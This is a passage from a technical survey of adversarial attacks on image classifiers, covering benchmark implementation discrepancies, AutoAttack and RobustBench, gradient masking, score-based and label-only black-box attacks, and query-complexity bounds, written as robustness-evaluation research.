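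### The same attack in different libraries

Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code reached 90.9% optimality, while the version in the ART library reached about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. With unlimited passes, the extra starts might have done no harm.

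The original code can also be weaker than a library version. On ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2% for ℓ2 and 39.1% for ℓ∞, while the version in the AdvLib library, which uses a different loss function by default, scored 95.9% and 97%. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's ℓ2 version of FMN scored 66.2%, compared with 97.6% for the original. Other faults were bugs, such as a version of DeepFool that crashed on certain labels.

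Some low scores in the benchmark look unreliable. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its success rate was 5.2%. An attack that alters almost no images should have an optimality score near zero, but the benchmark lists 66.2%. Checking the success rate and pass counts catches this kind of error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises practitioners to audit an implementation before they evaluate a model with it.

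### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For success at a fixed ε, the standard reference is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with fixed settings:

| Component | Type | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on the cross-entropy loss | Gradient, fixed budget | 100 steps |
| APGD on a targeted loss | Gradient, fixed budget | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | Gradient, minimum distortion | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
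| Square Attack | Score-based random search | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The two APGD components need 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes if they run in full, and FAB needs more per step than APGD. In all but one of 49 tests on published defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. In 13 of those tests, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

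RobustBench publishes leaderboards that rank defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a specific defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models on RobustBench's four leaderboards in July 2026, none of them newer than 2024. A MeanSparse model leads each leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Models | Accuracy of the leader, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AutoAttack's success rate |
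|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21.2% |

The last column is the success rate on correctly classified images, calculated as the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy without an attack. On the leading CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model, AutoAttack succeeds on only 19.6% of these images, so a hard-label attack that succeeds on 15% is not as weak as it seems.

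These figures hold only at the listed budgets, so using another ε requires rerunning AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, for example, is a sixth of BlackboxBench's. On undefended networks, a good gradient attack breaks nearly every image at the usual budgets, so the minimum distance is a more informative reference.

### When gradients mislead

AutoAttack includes a score-based attack because a gradient can be useless even when the attacker computes it correctly. Let $z_i$ be the logit of class i and $p_i$ its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

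$$\nabla L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

If the classifier gives the true class a probability $p_y$ close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0. All the terms are then tiny, and the computer may round them to zero. Multiplying a model's logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. At the original scale almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked, but dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate result. In their main tests, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left this model with 79.67% accuracy, Square Attack left it with 47.99%, and AutoAttack with 40.22%. A hard-label attack would be unaffected by the scale, because the labels it receives are the same. For the gradient attacks, the remedy was a loss that does not depend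 on scale:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\bigl(\max_{c \neq y} z_c\bigr) - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged.

A better loss does not help much when a network's output jumps as its input changes. The k-winners-take-all defence causes these jumps by keeping only the largest activations in each layer and setting the rest to zero, which makes the gradient a poor guide for an attack. The defence's original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein measured 32.34% with their targeted APGD and 20.44% with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. FAB, which relies on the gradient to locate the decision boundary, did not break any images.

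This result also casts doubt on part of AttackBench. On a CIFAR-10 model with the same defence, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8% for ℓ2, while FAB and DeepFool scored about 1%. All the tested attacks use gradients, so the 95.8% is relative to the best gradient attack. If a score-based attack finds smaller perturbations there, as it did for Croce and Hein at a fixed budget, the reference distances are too large. Cinà and colleagues leave adding gradient-free attacks to future work.

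On most defended CIFAR-10 models, the gradient attacks were clearly stronger than Square Attack. On the one ImageNet model tested with an ℓ∞ budget, targeted APGD reduced accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 46.8% for Square Attack. Across the 49 tests, however, the furthest each attack fell behind the best single attack was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted APGD. An attacker with full access can run all four and keep the best result.

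In a query-efficiency experiment, the reference for each image should be the smallest distortion found across several gradient attacks and the query-limited attacks under test. If a query-limited attack often beats the gradient attacks, the experimenter should suspect gradient masking or a faulty implementation before concluding that the query-limited attack is stronger.

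## Measuring attacks that see confidence scores

An attacker without gradients can still measure how the loss L changes when the image changes, because every query returns the scores used to calculate L. ZOO, NES and Bandits use these measurements to estimate the gradient, then move the image much as a gradient attack would. SimBA and Square Attack try a change and keep it if the scores improve, without estimating the gradient. SignHunter falls in between, since it finds only the signs of the gradient, by trial.

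### Estimating the gradient from score differences

For any direction v, two queries at a short distance h on either side of the image x give the slope of the loss along v:

$$\frac{L(x+hv) - L(x-hv)}{2h} \approx v^\top \nabla L(x).$$

This is the symmetric finite difference, and its error shrinks in proportion to h². A one-sided version reuses L(x) and needs one new query per direction, but its error shrinks only in proportion to h. If v changes a single input value, the result estimates that value's entry in the gradient. Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, so estimating its full gradient with symmetric differences takes 536,406 queries. An attacker with gradient access can compute it in one backward pass.

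*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) picks 128 input values, uses 256 queries to estimate their derivatives, updates only those values and picks again. The attack minimises the squared ℓ2 distortion plus a penalty that stays positive until the label changes. The penalty uses the logarithms of the probabilities because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack succeeded on every image with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 0.200, close to the 0.180 of the gradient attack it is based on.

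To save more queries on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to the full image, which cut the number of variables to 3,072. With a limit of 1,500 iterations, the attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images at a mean distortion of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the gradient attack. The paper reports running times instead of query counts, but 1,500 iterations of 256 queries each come to 384,000 queries per image. A targeted attack to change the label of one deliberately difficult image from "bagel" to "grand piano" first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

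The targeted attack of Ilyas and colleagues, whose median was 11,550 queries, gets a usable direction from far fewer measurements. It applies natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without derivatives. Instead of changing one input value at a time, it adds Gaussian noise $u_j$ to the whole image, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\bigr]\,u_j.$$

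Each term is a finite difference along $u_j$, multiplied by $u_j$. Pairing every noise vector with its opposite (antithetic sampling) makes the estimate less noisy. The attack then takes a PGD step along the sign of $\hat g$ and repeats with fresh noise. Ilyas and colleagues set σ to 0.001 and the population to 50, but their paper is ambiguous about how many queries each step uses. It is 50 (25 pairs) in the text but 100 (50 pairs) in the printed algorithm. The median run therefore took about 231 steps at 50 queries each, or about 115 at 100.

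A gradient estimate from 50 queries in 268,203 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, but an attack can succeed with an inaccurate direction. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) used the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's coordinates, chose the other signs at random and took one step of size 0.05. About 60% of all the signs were correct, and the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

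They also proved that, for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, NES performs almost as well as least squares, the best estimator for the same queries. Any large reduction in queries therefore had to come from prior knowledge, and they found two sources of it. Gradients at successive steps of an attack are alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the attacker can start each estimate from the previous one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, so the attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels.

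Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from a class of problems in which a player sees only the payoff of the action chosen. It carries a running estimate v of the gradient from step to step. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a small random vector u and form the candidates $q_1 = v + \delta u$ and $q_2 = v - \delta u$.
2. Query the image shifted slightly along $q_1$ and along $q_2$.
3. Move v towards the candidate that raised the loss more, by an amount proportional to the difference.
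4. Move the image along v.

A round costs two queries. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, v has 36 times fewer entries than the image. (Attacks such as PRGF and MCG take their prior knowledge from a surrogate model.)

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared Bandits with NES on 10,000 ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries per image. For ℓ∞ attacks on Inception-v3, NES failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries over its successes. Bandits failed on 4.6% and averaged 1,117. Averages over successes are again misleading for a version of Bandits without the tiles. It failed on 11.6% of images, about half as often as NES, but its average was slightly higher, at 1,781 queries, because it also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, it averaged 1,214.

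### Searching by trial

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the gradient estimate. Their attack, SimBA, goes through a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 in random order. For each direction q, it adds a fixed step s·q to the image and queries the classifier. If the probability of the true class falls, SimBA keeps the step. If not, it tries −s·q, and if that fails too, it discards q. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

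Because the directions are perpendicular, T accepted steps of size s produce an ℓ2 distortion of at most s√T. Guo and colleagues write the step size as ε, which is easy to mistake for a perturbation budget. With their step size of 0.2, 625 accepted steps produce a distortion of at most 5.

The directions can be single colour values of single pixels, or smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the frequency decomposition used in JPEG compression. For the DCT version, Guo and colleagues started with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and added more if these ran out. On ResNet-50, 98% of these low-frequency patterns lowered the true class's probability when either added to the image or subtracted from it, compared with 73% of the single-pixel directions.

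On 1,000 ImageNet images, the pixel version of SimBA averaged 1,665 queries, with 98.6% success and a mean distortion of 3.98. The DCT version averaged 1,283 queries (the paper's text has 1,232), with 97.8% success and a mean distortion of 3.06. The median query counts were 944 for the pixel version and 582 for the DCT version. On CIFAR-10, the DCT version's wave patterns did not help. It averaged 353 queries, compared with 322 for the pixel version, presumably because a smaller search space helps less when the images are already small.

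Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's vision service, trying to remove the top three labels from 50 images. SimBA succeeded on about 70% within 5,000 queries, compared with 25% for a low-frequency variant of the Boundary Attack that used only labels.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduces SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient. These are all an ℓ∞ attack needs to take one step of size ε. SignHunter starts from a guess s with an entry of +1 or −1 for every input value. It flips all the signs at once, then each half in turn, then each quarter, and so on, with one query of x + εs per flip. It keeps a flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far.

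This works because the slope of the loss along s is a sum over the input values, $\sum_i s_i\,(\nabla L)_i$. Flipping a block's signs reverses its contribution to the sum, so the loss rises if those signs were wrong on balance, weighted by the size of the derivatives. A complete pass over n values needs about 2n queries, which is more than half a million on Inception-v3. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack can finish the level with blocks of about 66 values and part of the next. It rarely has to go that far because a rough set of signs is usually enough.

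Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that their attack, SignHunter, needed an average of 12 queries and never failed on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, it lowered accuracy to 47.16% with 5,000 queries. PGD, which uses the gradient, lowered it to 45.71% with 20 steps and 10 restarts. SignHunter is weaker in the ℓ2 norm, where it has to spread the budget evenly over every value. In ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, Bandits was more efficient than SignHunter at success rates above about 35%.

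### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, simplified the search further. Their ℓ∞ attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour channel goes up or down by ε at random. Each later iteration costs one query:

1. Choose a square patch at a random position, with a side length set by a schedule.
2. For each colour channel, draw one random sign and add +2ε or −2ε to the whole patch.
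3. Project the result back into the ε-ball and the valid range of pixel values, giving a candidate $\hat x_{\text{new}}$.
4. Query the candidate and compute its margin M.

The acceptance rule is

$$\hat x \leftarrow \hat x_{\text{new}} \quad \text{if } M(\hat x_{\text{new}}) < M^*,$$

where $M^*$ is the lowest margin so far. Otherwise the attack drops the candidate.

The step of 2ε keeps the perturbation at the edge of the ball. Suppose an original value is 0.50, ε is 0.05 and the current value is 0.55. Subtracting 2ε gives 0.45, the opposite edge. Adding 2ε gives 0.65, which the projection returns to 0.55. Each value therefore stays exactly ε from its original unless the original is close to black or white.

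The patches shrink during the attack, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. The schedule sets the share p of the image that a patch covers, and the side length is the nearest whole number to √(p·w²) for an image w pixels wide. For 10,000 iterations, p starts at 5% and halves eight times. For 224-pixel images that gives:

| Iterations (approximate) | Share of the image | Side length in pixels |
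|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

For other query budgets, the schedule scales in proportion. With 5,000 queries the halvings come at iterations 5, 25, 100 and so on, so a 5,000-query run is not the first half of a 10,000-query run. Reading a long run's success rate at a smaller budget therefore measures a different attack from the one an attacker with that budget would use.

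The ℓ2 version needs a different update because all values share one ℓ2 budget. It picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget in the other, keeping the total distortion at ε.

On 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, Square Attack made ResNet-50 misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly, using an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the random stripes that the attack starts with were enough to fool the classifier on at least half the images. Ten repetitions on ResNet-50 with different random seeds gave an average of 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2, so chance does not explain the gaps between Square Attack and competing attacks.

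Targeted attacks need far more queries than untargeted ones. On Inception-v3 with a limit of 100,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on every image with an average of 4,584 queries. Its median of 2,859 was about a quarter of the NES median at the same ε. For this setting, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with the cross-entropy loss on the target class. They suspected that with 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring class other than the target changes from one iteration to the next, so changes to the image tend to cancel out. Their targeted ℓ2 attack did worse, failing on 33.5% of images, compared with 24.5% for Bandits and 25.5% for the DCT version of SimBA.

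### Why the query counts fell

The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with at most 10,000 queries. The NES rows come from Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, whose perturbation budgets the later papers adopted. The other rows come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who reran Bandits after fixing its code, which had skipped an image preprocessing step when selecting the images to attack. The last column counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

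| Attack | Norm, ε | Queries per step | ASR | AQN, successes only | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100 | 77.8% | 1,735 | about 3,570 |
| Bandits | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 2 | 96.6% | 957 | about 1,260 |
| SignHunter | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1 | 99.0% | 471 | about 570 |
| Square Attack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1 | 99.7% | 197 | about 230 |
| NES | ℓ2, 5 | 10 | 65.6% | 2,938 | about 5,370 |
| Bandits | ℓ2, 5 | 2 | 90.2% | 1,486 | about 2,320 |
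| SimBA (DCT) | ℓ2, 5 | 1 or 2 | 64.5% | 651 | about 3,970 |
| Square Attack | ℓ2, 5 | 1 | 92.9% | 1,100 | about 1,730 |

SimBA's design explains why it has the lowest success-only average of the ℓ2 attacks but one of the worst success rates. Its steps are perpendicular, so a later step cannot undo a bad one, and each accepted step adds distortion. Once the total reaches the limit of 5, more queries cannot help. SimBA therefore either succeeds early or fails, and failures are left out of the average. On ResNet-50, its success-only average was 582 queries, against 616 for Square Attack. On the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all broke, SimBA averaged 563 queries and Square Attack 287.

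Much of the drop in query counts comes from searching at the edge of the ℓ∞ ball. When the loss is roughly linear near the image, the most damaging point in the ball is a corner, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε. NES spends nearly all its queries on images that differ from the current one by about 0.001 per value. These queries measure the slope of the loss but seldom flip the label. SignHunter and Square Attack query corners, so each query also tests a candidate adversarial image.

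Image structure explains most of the rest. Convolutional networks, which process an image through small sliding filters, respond strongly to a compact patch of uniform colour, because many filters then see the same change across their whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50 by removing features of Square Attack one at a time:

| Version of the ℓ∞ Square Attack | AQN | MQN |
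|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, independent signs, random start | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels, independent signs, striped start | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour channel, striped start | 339 | 53 |
| Square patch, independent signs, striped start | 153 | 15 |
| Square patch, one sign per colour channel, random start | 91 | 26 |
| Square patch, one sign per colour channel, striped start | 73 | 11 |

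None of these versions failed on any image, so their averages are comparable. The version in the top row searches the edge of the ball with no knowledge of images and averages 393 queries. NES on a ResNet-50 failed on 10.4% of images and averaged 1,397 queries over the rest, or about 2,290 with failures counted as 10,000. Going by these figures, corner search with a simple acceptance rule cut queries by a factor of about six, and image structure cut them by another factor of five. The split is approximate, since the NES figure comes from a different paper.

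Part of the apparent progress comes from how the papers ran their comparisons. On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues reported an average of 28,174 queries for NES, with 85.4% success, and 5,251 for Bandits, with 80.5%. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tuned their settings by grid search and reported 2,193 queries for NES and 993 for Bandits in ℓ2 attacks on the same architecture, both with about 90% success. Guo and colleagues used default settings, and the two papers' query limits probably differed too. Most of SimBA's seventeenfold gain over NES, from 28,174 queries to 1,665, disappears when NES is tuned.

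The ZOO figure also exaggerates the fall in query counts because ZOO looks for the smallest distortion it can find, while the later attacks stop as soon as they succeed within a budget. ZOO reached an ℓ2 distortion of 1.20, and the later attacks were allowed 5. Their ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 is generous too. It equals 12.75 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say that the perturbations are visible. When they cut ε to about a third of that, 4/255, on ResNet-50, the average rose about ninefold, from 73 queries to 652, and the median rose from 11 to 213, with 0.3% failures.

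### The baseline in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers disagree on a score-based baseline. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes SimBA as a "strong baseline" among black-box attacks and attributes its query efficiency to its perpendicular directions. *DP-TRAE* (2025), which uses adversarial changes to protect the privacy of images, builds on SimBA's random steps but changes neighbouring pixels together in blocks, because perturbing single pixels takes too many queries. Bandits saved queries in the same way with its tiles.

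SimBA is easier to beat than Square Attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 5 on ResNet-50, the DCT version of SimBA failed on 12.7% of images and Square Attack on 0.7%. A new method that halves SimBA's query count may still need more queries than Square Attack, which dates from 2019, and a paper that compares the method only with SimBA won't show whether it does.

Robustness evaluations now largely use Square Attack as part of AutoAttack. The general loop for score-based attacks in Fu et al. (2026) also uses Square Attack's acceptance rule. But AutoAttack reports only robust accuracy, not the average or median query count. To report query counts, an evaluator has to log the iteration at which each image is first misclassified and state the budget N that set the patch schedule.

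## What a single label tells the attacker

Small changes to the clean image don't affect its label, so an attacker who sees only labels has to work at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. Each label there gives the sign of a quantity that a score-based attacker could measure exactly. Losing the size of that quantity makes a gradient estimate only slightly worse, and most of the extra queries that hard-label attacks need have other causes.

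### Reading a sign at the boundary

Let b be a point on the decision boundary, where the margin M is zero. Let u be a direction of length 1 and δ a small distance. Then

$$M(b+\delta u) \approx M(b) + \delta\, u^\top \nabla M(b) = \delta\, u^\top \nabla M(b).$$

With scores, the attacker can calculate this number from one query. With labels, the attacker sees only whether it is negative.

The starting point has to be extremely close to the boundary for the labels to be informative. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and its component along the gradient is typically about 1/√d, or 0.0026 for a 224-pixel ImageNet image. A probe of length δ therefore moves the image only about 0.0026δ towards or away from the boundary. If the starting point is twice that far from the boundary, only about 2.3% of probes cross it, and each label gives about 0.16 bits of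 information instead of the maximum of 1. The HopSkipJump attack therefore uses a binary search to return to the boundary before each new estimate.

Longer probes would tolerate a less exact starting point, but they also pick up the curvature of the boundary. Chen and colleagues proved that the cosine between HopSkipJump's expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

$$1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla M\|_2^2},$$

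where L limits how fast the gradient can change. To keep this error small, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d. At an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, a probe of length 10/d changes each value of a 224-pixel image by about 0.0000002. One step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is 0.004, so an attack on a service that accepts only such files needs much longer probes.

### How much accuracy the signs lose

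Let $g$ be the true gradient scaled to length 1. The attacker picks $q$ random unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_q$, all perpendicular to one another. Let $\beta_i = u_i^\top g$ be the component of $g$ along $u_i$.

With exact score differences, the attacker knows every $\beta_i$ up to a common factor and can form the estimate $\sum_i \beta_i u_i$. This is the projection of g onto the space that the q directions span, and no other vector in that space is closer in angle to g. Its squared cosine with g is $\sum_i \beta_i^2$. A complete set of d perpendicular directions would have squared components adding up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same mean, 1/d. The expected squared cosine is therefore

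$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]_{\text{scores}} = \frac{q}{d}.$$

With labels, the estimate is $\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\beta_i)\,u_i$, which has length √q. Its cosine with g is $\frac{1}{\sqrt q}\sum_i |\beta_i|$, and squaring gives

$$\cos^2 = \frac{1}{q}\sum_i \beta_i^2 + \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \neq j} |\beta_i||\beta_j|.$$

The first sum contributes 1/d on average. The second has q(q − 1) terms, so the only missing piece is the mean of $|\beta_i||\beta_j|$. The pair $(\beta_i, \beta_j)$ is equally likely to point any way in its plane, so it can be written as (ρ cos φ, ρ sin φ), with φ uniform and independent of ρ. The mean of ρ² is 2/d, and the mean of |cos φ sin φ| is 1/π. Their product is 2/(πd), which gives

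$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]_{\text{signs}} = \frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

Ma, Xu and colleagues published this formula, with a longer proof, in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (2025). They derived it for the gradient of the ray distance, but the geometry is the same for the margin.

The two formulas agree at q = 1, because with one direction the attacker only needs to know which way to move along it. For large q, the ratio between them approaches π/2, or about 1.57, so matching 200 score differences takes 314 signs. With q = d, scores recover the gradient exactly, while signs reach a squared cosine of 2/π, which is a cosine of about 0.80. More signs along the same perpendicular directions don't raise this limit, because they don't reveal the relative sizes of the gradient's components.

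The squared cosine is the right measure because it sets how much progress a step can make. If a function's gradient changes at a rate of at most L, a step of the best length in a direction with cosine γ to the downhill direction is guaranteed to lower the function by

$$\frac{\gamma^2\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2}{2L}.$$

For a 224-pixel ImageNet image and q = 200, the formulas give a typical cosine with the gradient of 0.036 from scores and 0.029 from signs, so both estimates are within about two degrees of perpendicular to it. The guaranteed progress is 0.13% of an exact gradient step with scores and 0.085% with signs. Matching the guarantee of one exact step takes about d score queries or 1.57d label queries, for any batch size q that is large but far below d. Real attacks often do much better than these calculated guarantees.

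### Searching a smaller space

The dimension of the search space matters far more than the loss of scores. If the attacker draws coarse patterns with 3 × 56 × 56 values and enlarges them to the full image, the search space has 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth as many as the full image. With the same 200 directions, the cosines are then four times as large.

| Search space | Dimensions | Cosine from 200 score differences | Cosine from 200 signs |
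|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| 3 × 56 × 56 patterns | 9,408 | 0.146 | 0.116 |

The second row applies when the gradient lies entirely in the smaller space. If only a share s of its squared length lies there, both squared cosines are multiplied by s. At s = 1/2, the cosines would be 0.103 and 0.082. A randomly chosen subspace of this size would contain a share of 1/16 on average, and at that value the gain disappears.

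The assumption seems to hold well enough in practice. Xu and colleagues tested their momentum attack with and without a 3 × 56 × 56 subspace on Swin Transformer, which takes 224-pixel images. After 10,000 queries, the subspace cut the mean ℓ2 distortion from 7.21 to 3.99 in untargeted attacks and from 12.99 to 8.31 in targeted ones. QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump, relies on the same idea. The improvement shows only that the subspace contains more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size would. A subspace can also exclude the smallest perturbation, which matters more as the attack gets close to the minimum.

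An attacker who doesn't know the useful directions in advance can still exploit the fact that there are few of them. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) treats the gradient as an unknown signal and recovers it from one-bit answers using compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements. Its method needs fewer queries than earlier ones when the function has low-dimensional structure.

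### Counting one full iteration

Besides the queries that collect signs, each iteration of a hard-label attack needs about log₂(range/tolerance) queries for a boundary search and more queries to find a suitable step size.

With a fixed step size, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from 200 one-sided differences uses 201 queries per step, one at the current image and one in each direction.

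An attack that stays at a boundary point, like HopSkipJump, uses 200 queries to find which side of the boundary nearby probes fall on. It then tries a long step and shortens it until the resulting image is misclassified, using one query per trial. A binary search along the line back to the original image then finds the boundary again. Probes of length D/d, where D is the distance to the original, move the image about D/d^1.5 towards or away from the boundary, so the search must locate the boundary to about that precision. That takes log₂(d^1.5) ≈ 26 queries at d = 150,528.

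An attack that minimises the ray distance, such as Sign-OPT, gets each sign from one query at the current distance. Choosing the step size takes more queries, because the attack has to measure the distance in each new direction with a separate binary search. Ma and colleagues stop that search at a tolerance of 0.0001 on ImageNet, which takes about 17 queries if the distance is around 10.

The next table gives estimates, not published results, assuming three step-size trials for the boundary attack and five for the ray attack.

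| Queries in one iteration, d = 150,528 | Scores | Labels, boundary point | Labels, ray distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 200 directions | 201 | 200 | 200 |
| Step size and boundary search | 0 | 3 + 26 | 5 × 17 |
| Total | 201 | 229 | 285 |
| Total with 314 signs, to match the accuracy of scores | 201 | 343 | 399 |

An attack that sees only labels needs 1.7 to 2 times as many queries as one that sees scores to take an equally accurate step. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries as their full-score attack, but much of that gap came from the many queries they used to build a substitute for the scores. A hard-label attack also has to take many steps to shrink its large starting distortion, and it cannot search near the clean image as Square Attack does.

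The table also shows why hard-label attacks came to use only signs. OPT, the predecessor of Sign-OPT, measured the ray distance in full for every direction. At 17 queries per measurement, 200 directions take 3,400 queries. An exact distance is as useful as 1.57 signs, but a sign takes only one query, so using signs is about 11 times as query-efficient.

Each iteration uses a fixed number of queries on top of the batch, and a large batch spreads these over more signs. Small batches let the attacker change direction more often. Ma and colleagues varied q between 20 and 200 in an attack on Swin Transformer guided by a surrogate model. Smaller values did better early on and worse once the attack had used many queries. In their experiments, HopSkipJump was set to start at 100 directions and use up to 10,000.

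### How few answers could be enough

Any attack that uses only yes-or-no answers is subject to a simple counting limit. After N answers there are at most 2^N possible sequences, so a deterministic attack can end up with at most 2^N different direction estimates. Suppose the true gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. An estimate has cosine c or better with the directions in a cap of the sphere around it, and in high dimensions this cap covers a share of roughly $(1-c^2)^{d/2}$. The 2^N caps have to cover most of the sphere, which requires

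$$N \gtrsim \frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-c^2}.$$

The exact formula for the area of a cap, which Ma and colleagues use in their proofs, raises the counting limit by only a few answers. For the cosine of 0.029 that 200 signs achieve, the limit is 92 answers with the approximation and 97 with the exact formula, so the sign estimate uses about twice as many answers as the limit.

The counting limit is loose at low accuracy, however. For small c it allows N answers to reach a squared cosine of about 1.39N/d, more than the N/d that exact score differences reach. A sign contains no more information than the number it comes from, so for small probes the score formula is the tighter limit up to a squared cosine of 1/2, where the two limits meet. In this range, sign-based estimation is therefore within a factor of π/2 of the best that any small probes could do, with or without scores. Above 1/2, the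 counting limit is tighter.

| Target cosine, d = 150,528 | Exact score differences | Signs along perpendicular directions | Counting limit for yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 135 | 212 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 1,505 | 2,364 | 1,091 |
| 0.5 | 37,632 | 59,112 | 31,237 |
| 0.9 | 121,928 | out of reach | 180,327 |

All the entries follow from the formulas above. Practical attacks fall in the first two rows, where better processing of the labels could save at most about a third of the queries spent on each estimate. Reducing queries further requires prior knowledge of the gradient or fewer steps.

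Guessing whole directions at random takes far more queries than combining signs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, studied attacks that use only patterns of +1 and −1. They proved that a random set of patterns is guaranteed to contain one with cosine ζ to the gradient once the set's size reaches a number that grows exponentially with dζ². The number of queries needed to combine signs grows only in proportion to dζ². They name the dimension and the accumulation of wrong signs as the main obstacles for RayS and related attacks, which flip the signs of whole blocks of pixels. If a block contains gradient entries of both signs, their effects cancel and the label is less informative.

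### Lower bounds for trained classifiers

The counting argument limits how well an attacker can estimate a gradient. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a whole attack. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample. It asks q yes-or-no questions about the classifier, then commits to one rule for perturbing every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q at which, for 99% of training samples, the rule causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge could.

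Their main theorem shows that q is at least log₂((1 − κ)/P), where P is the largest probability that any one fixed rule works against a classifier trained on a random sample, and κ is the allowed chance of failure. This is because q answers let the attacker choose among 2^q rules, each of which works with probability at most P, so 2^q·P has to be at least 1 − κ.

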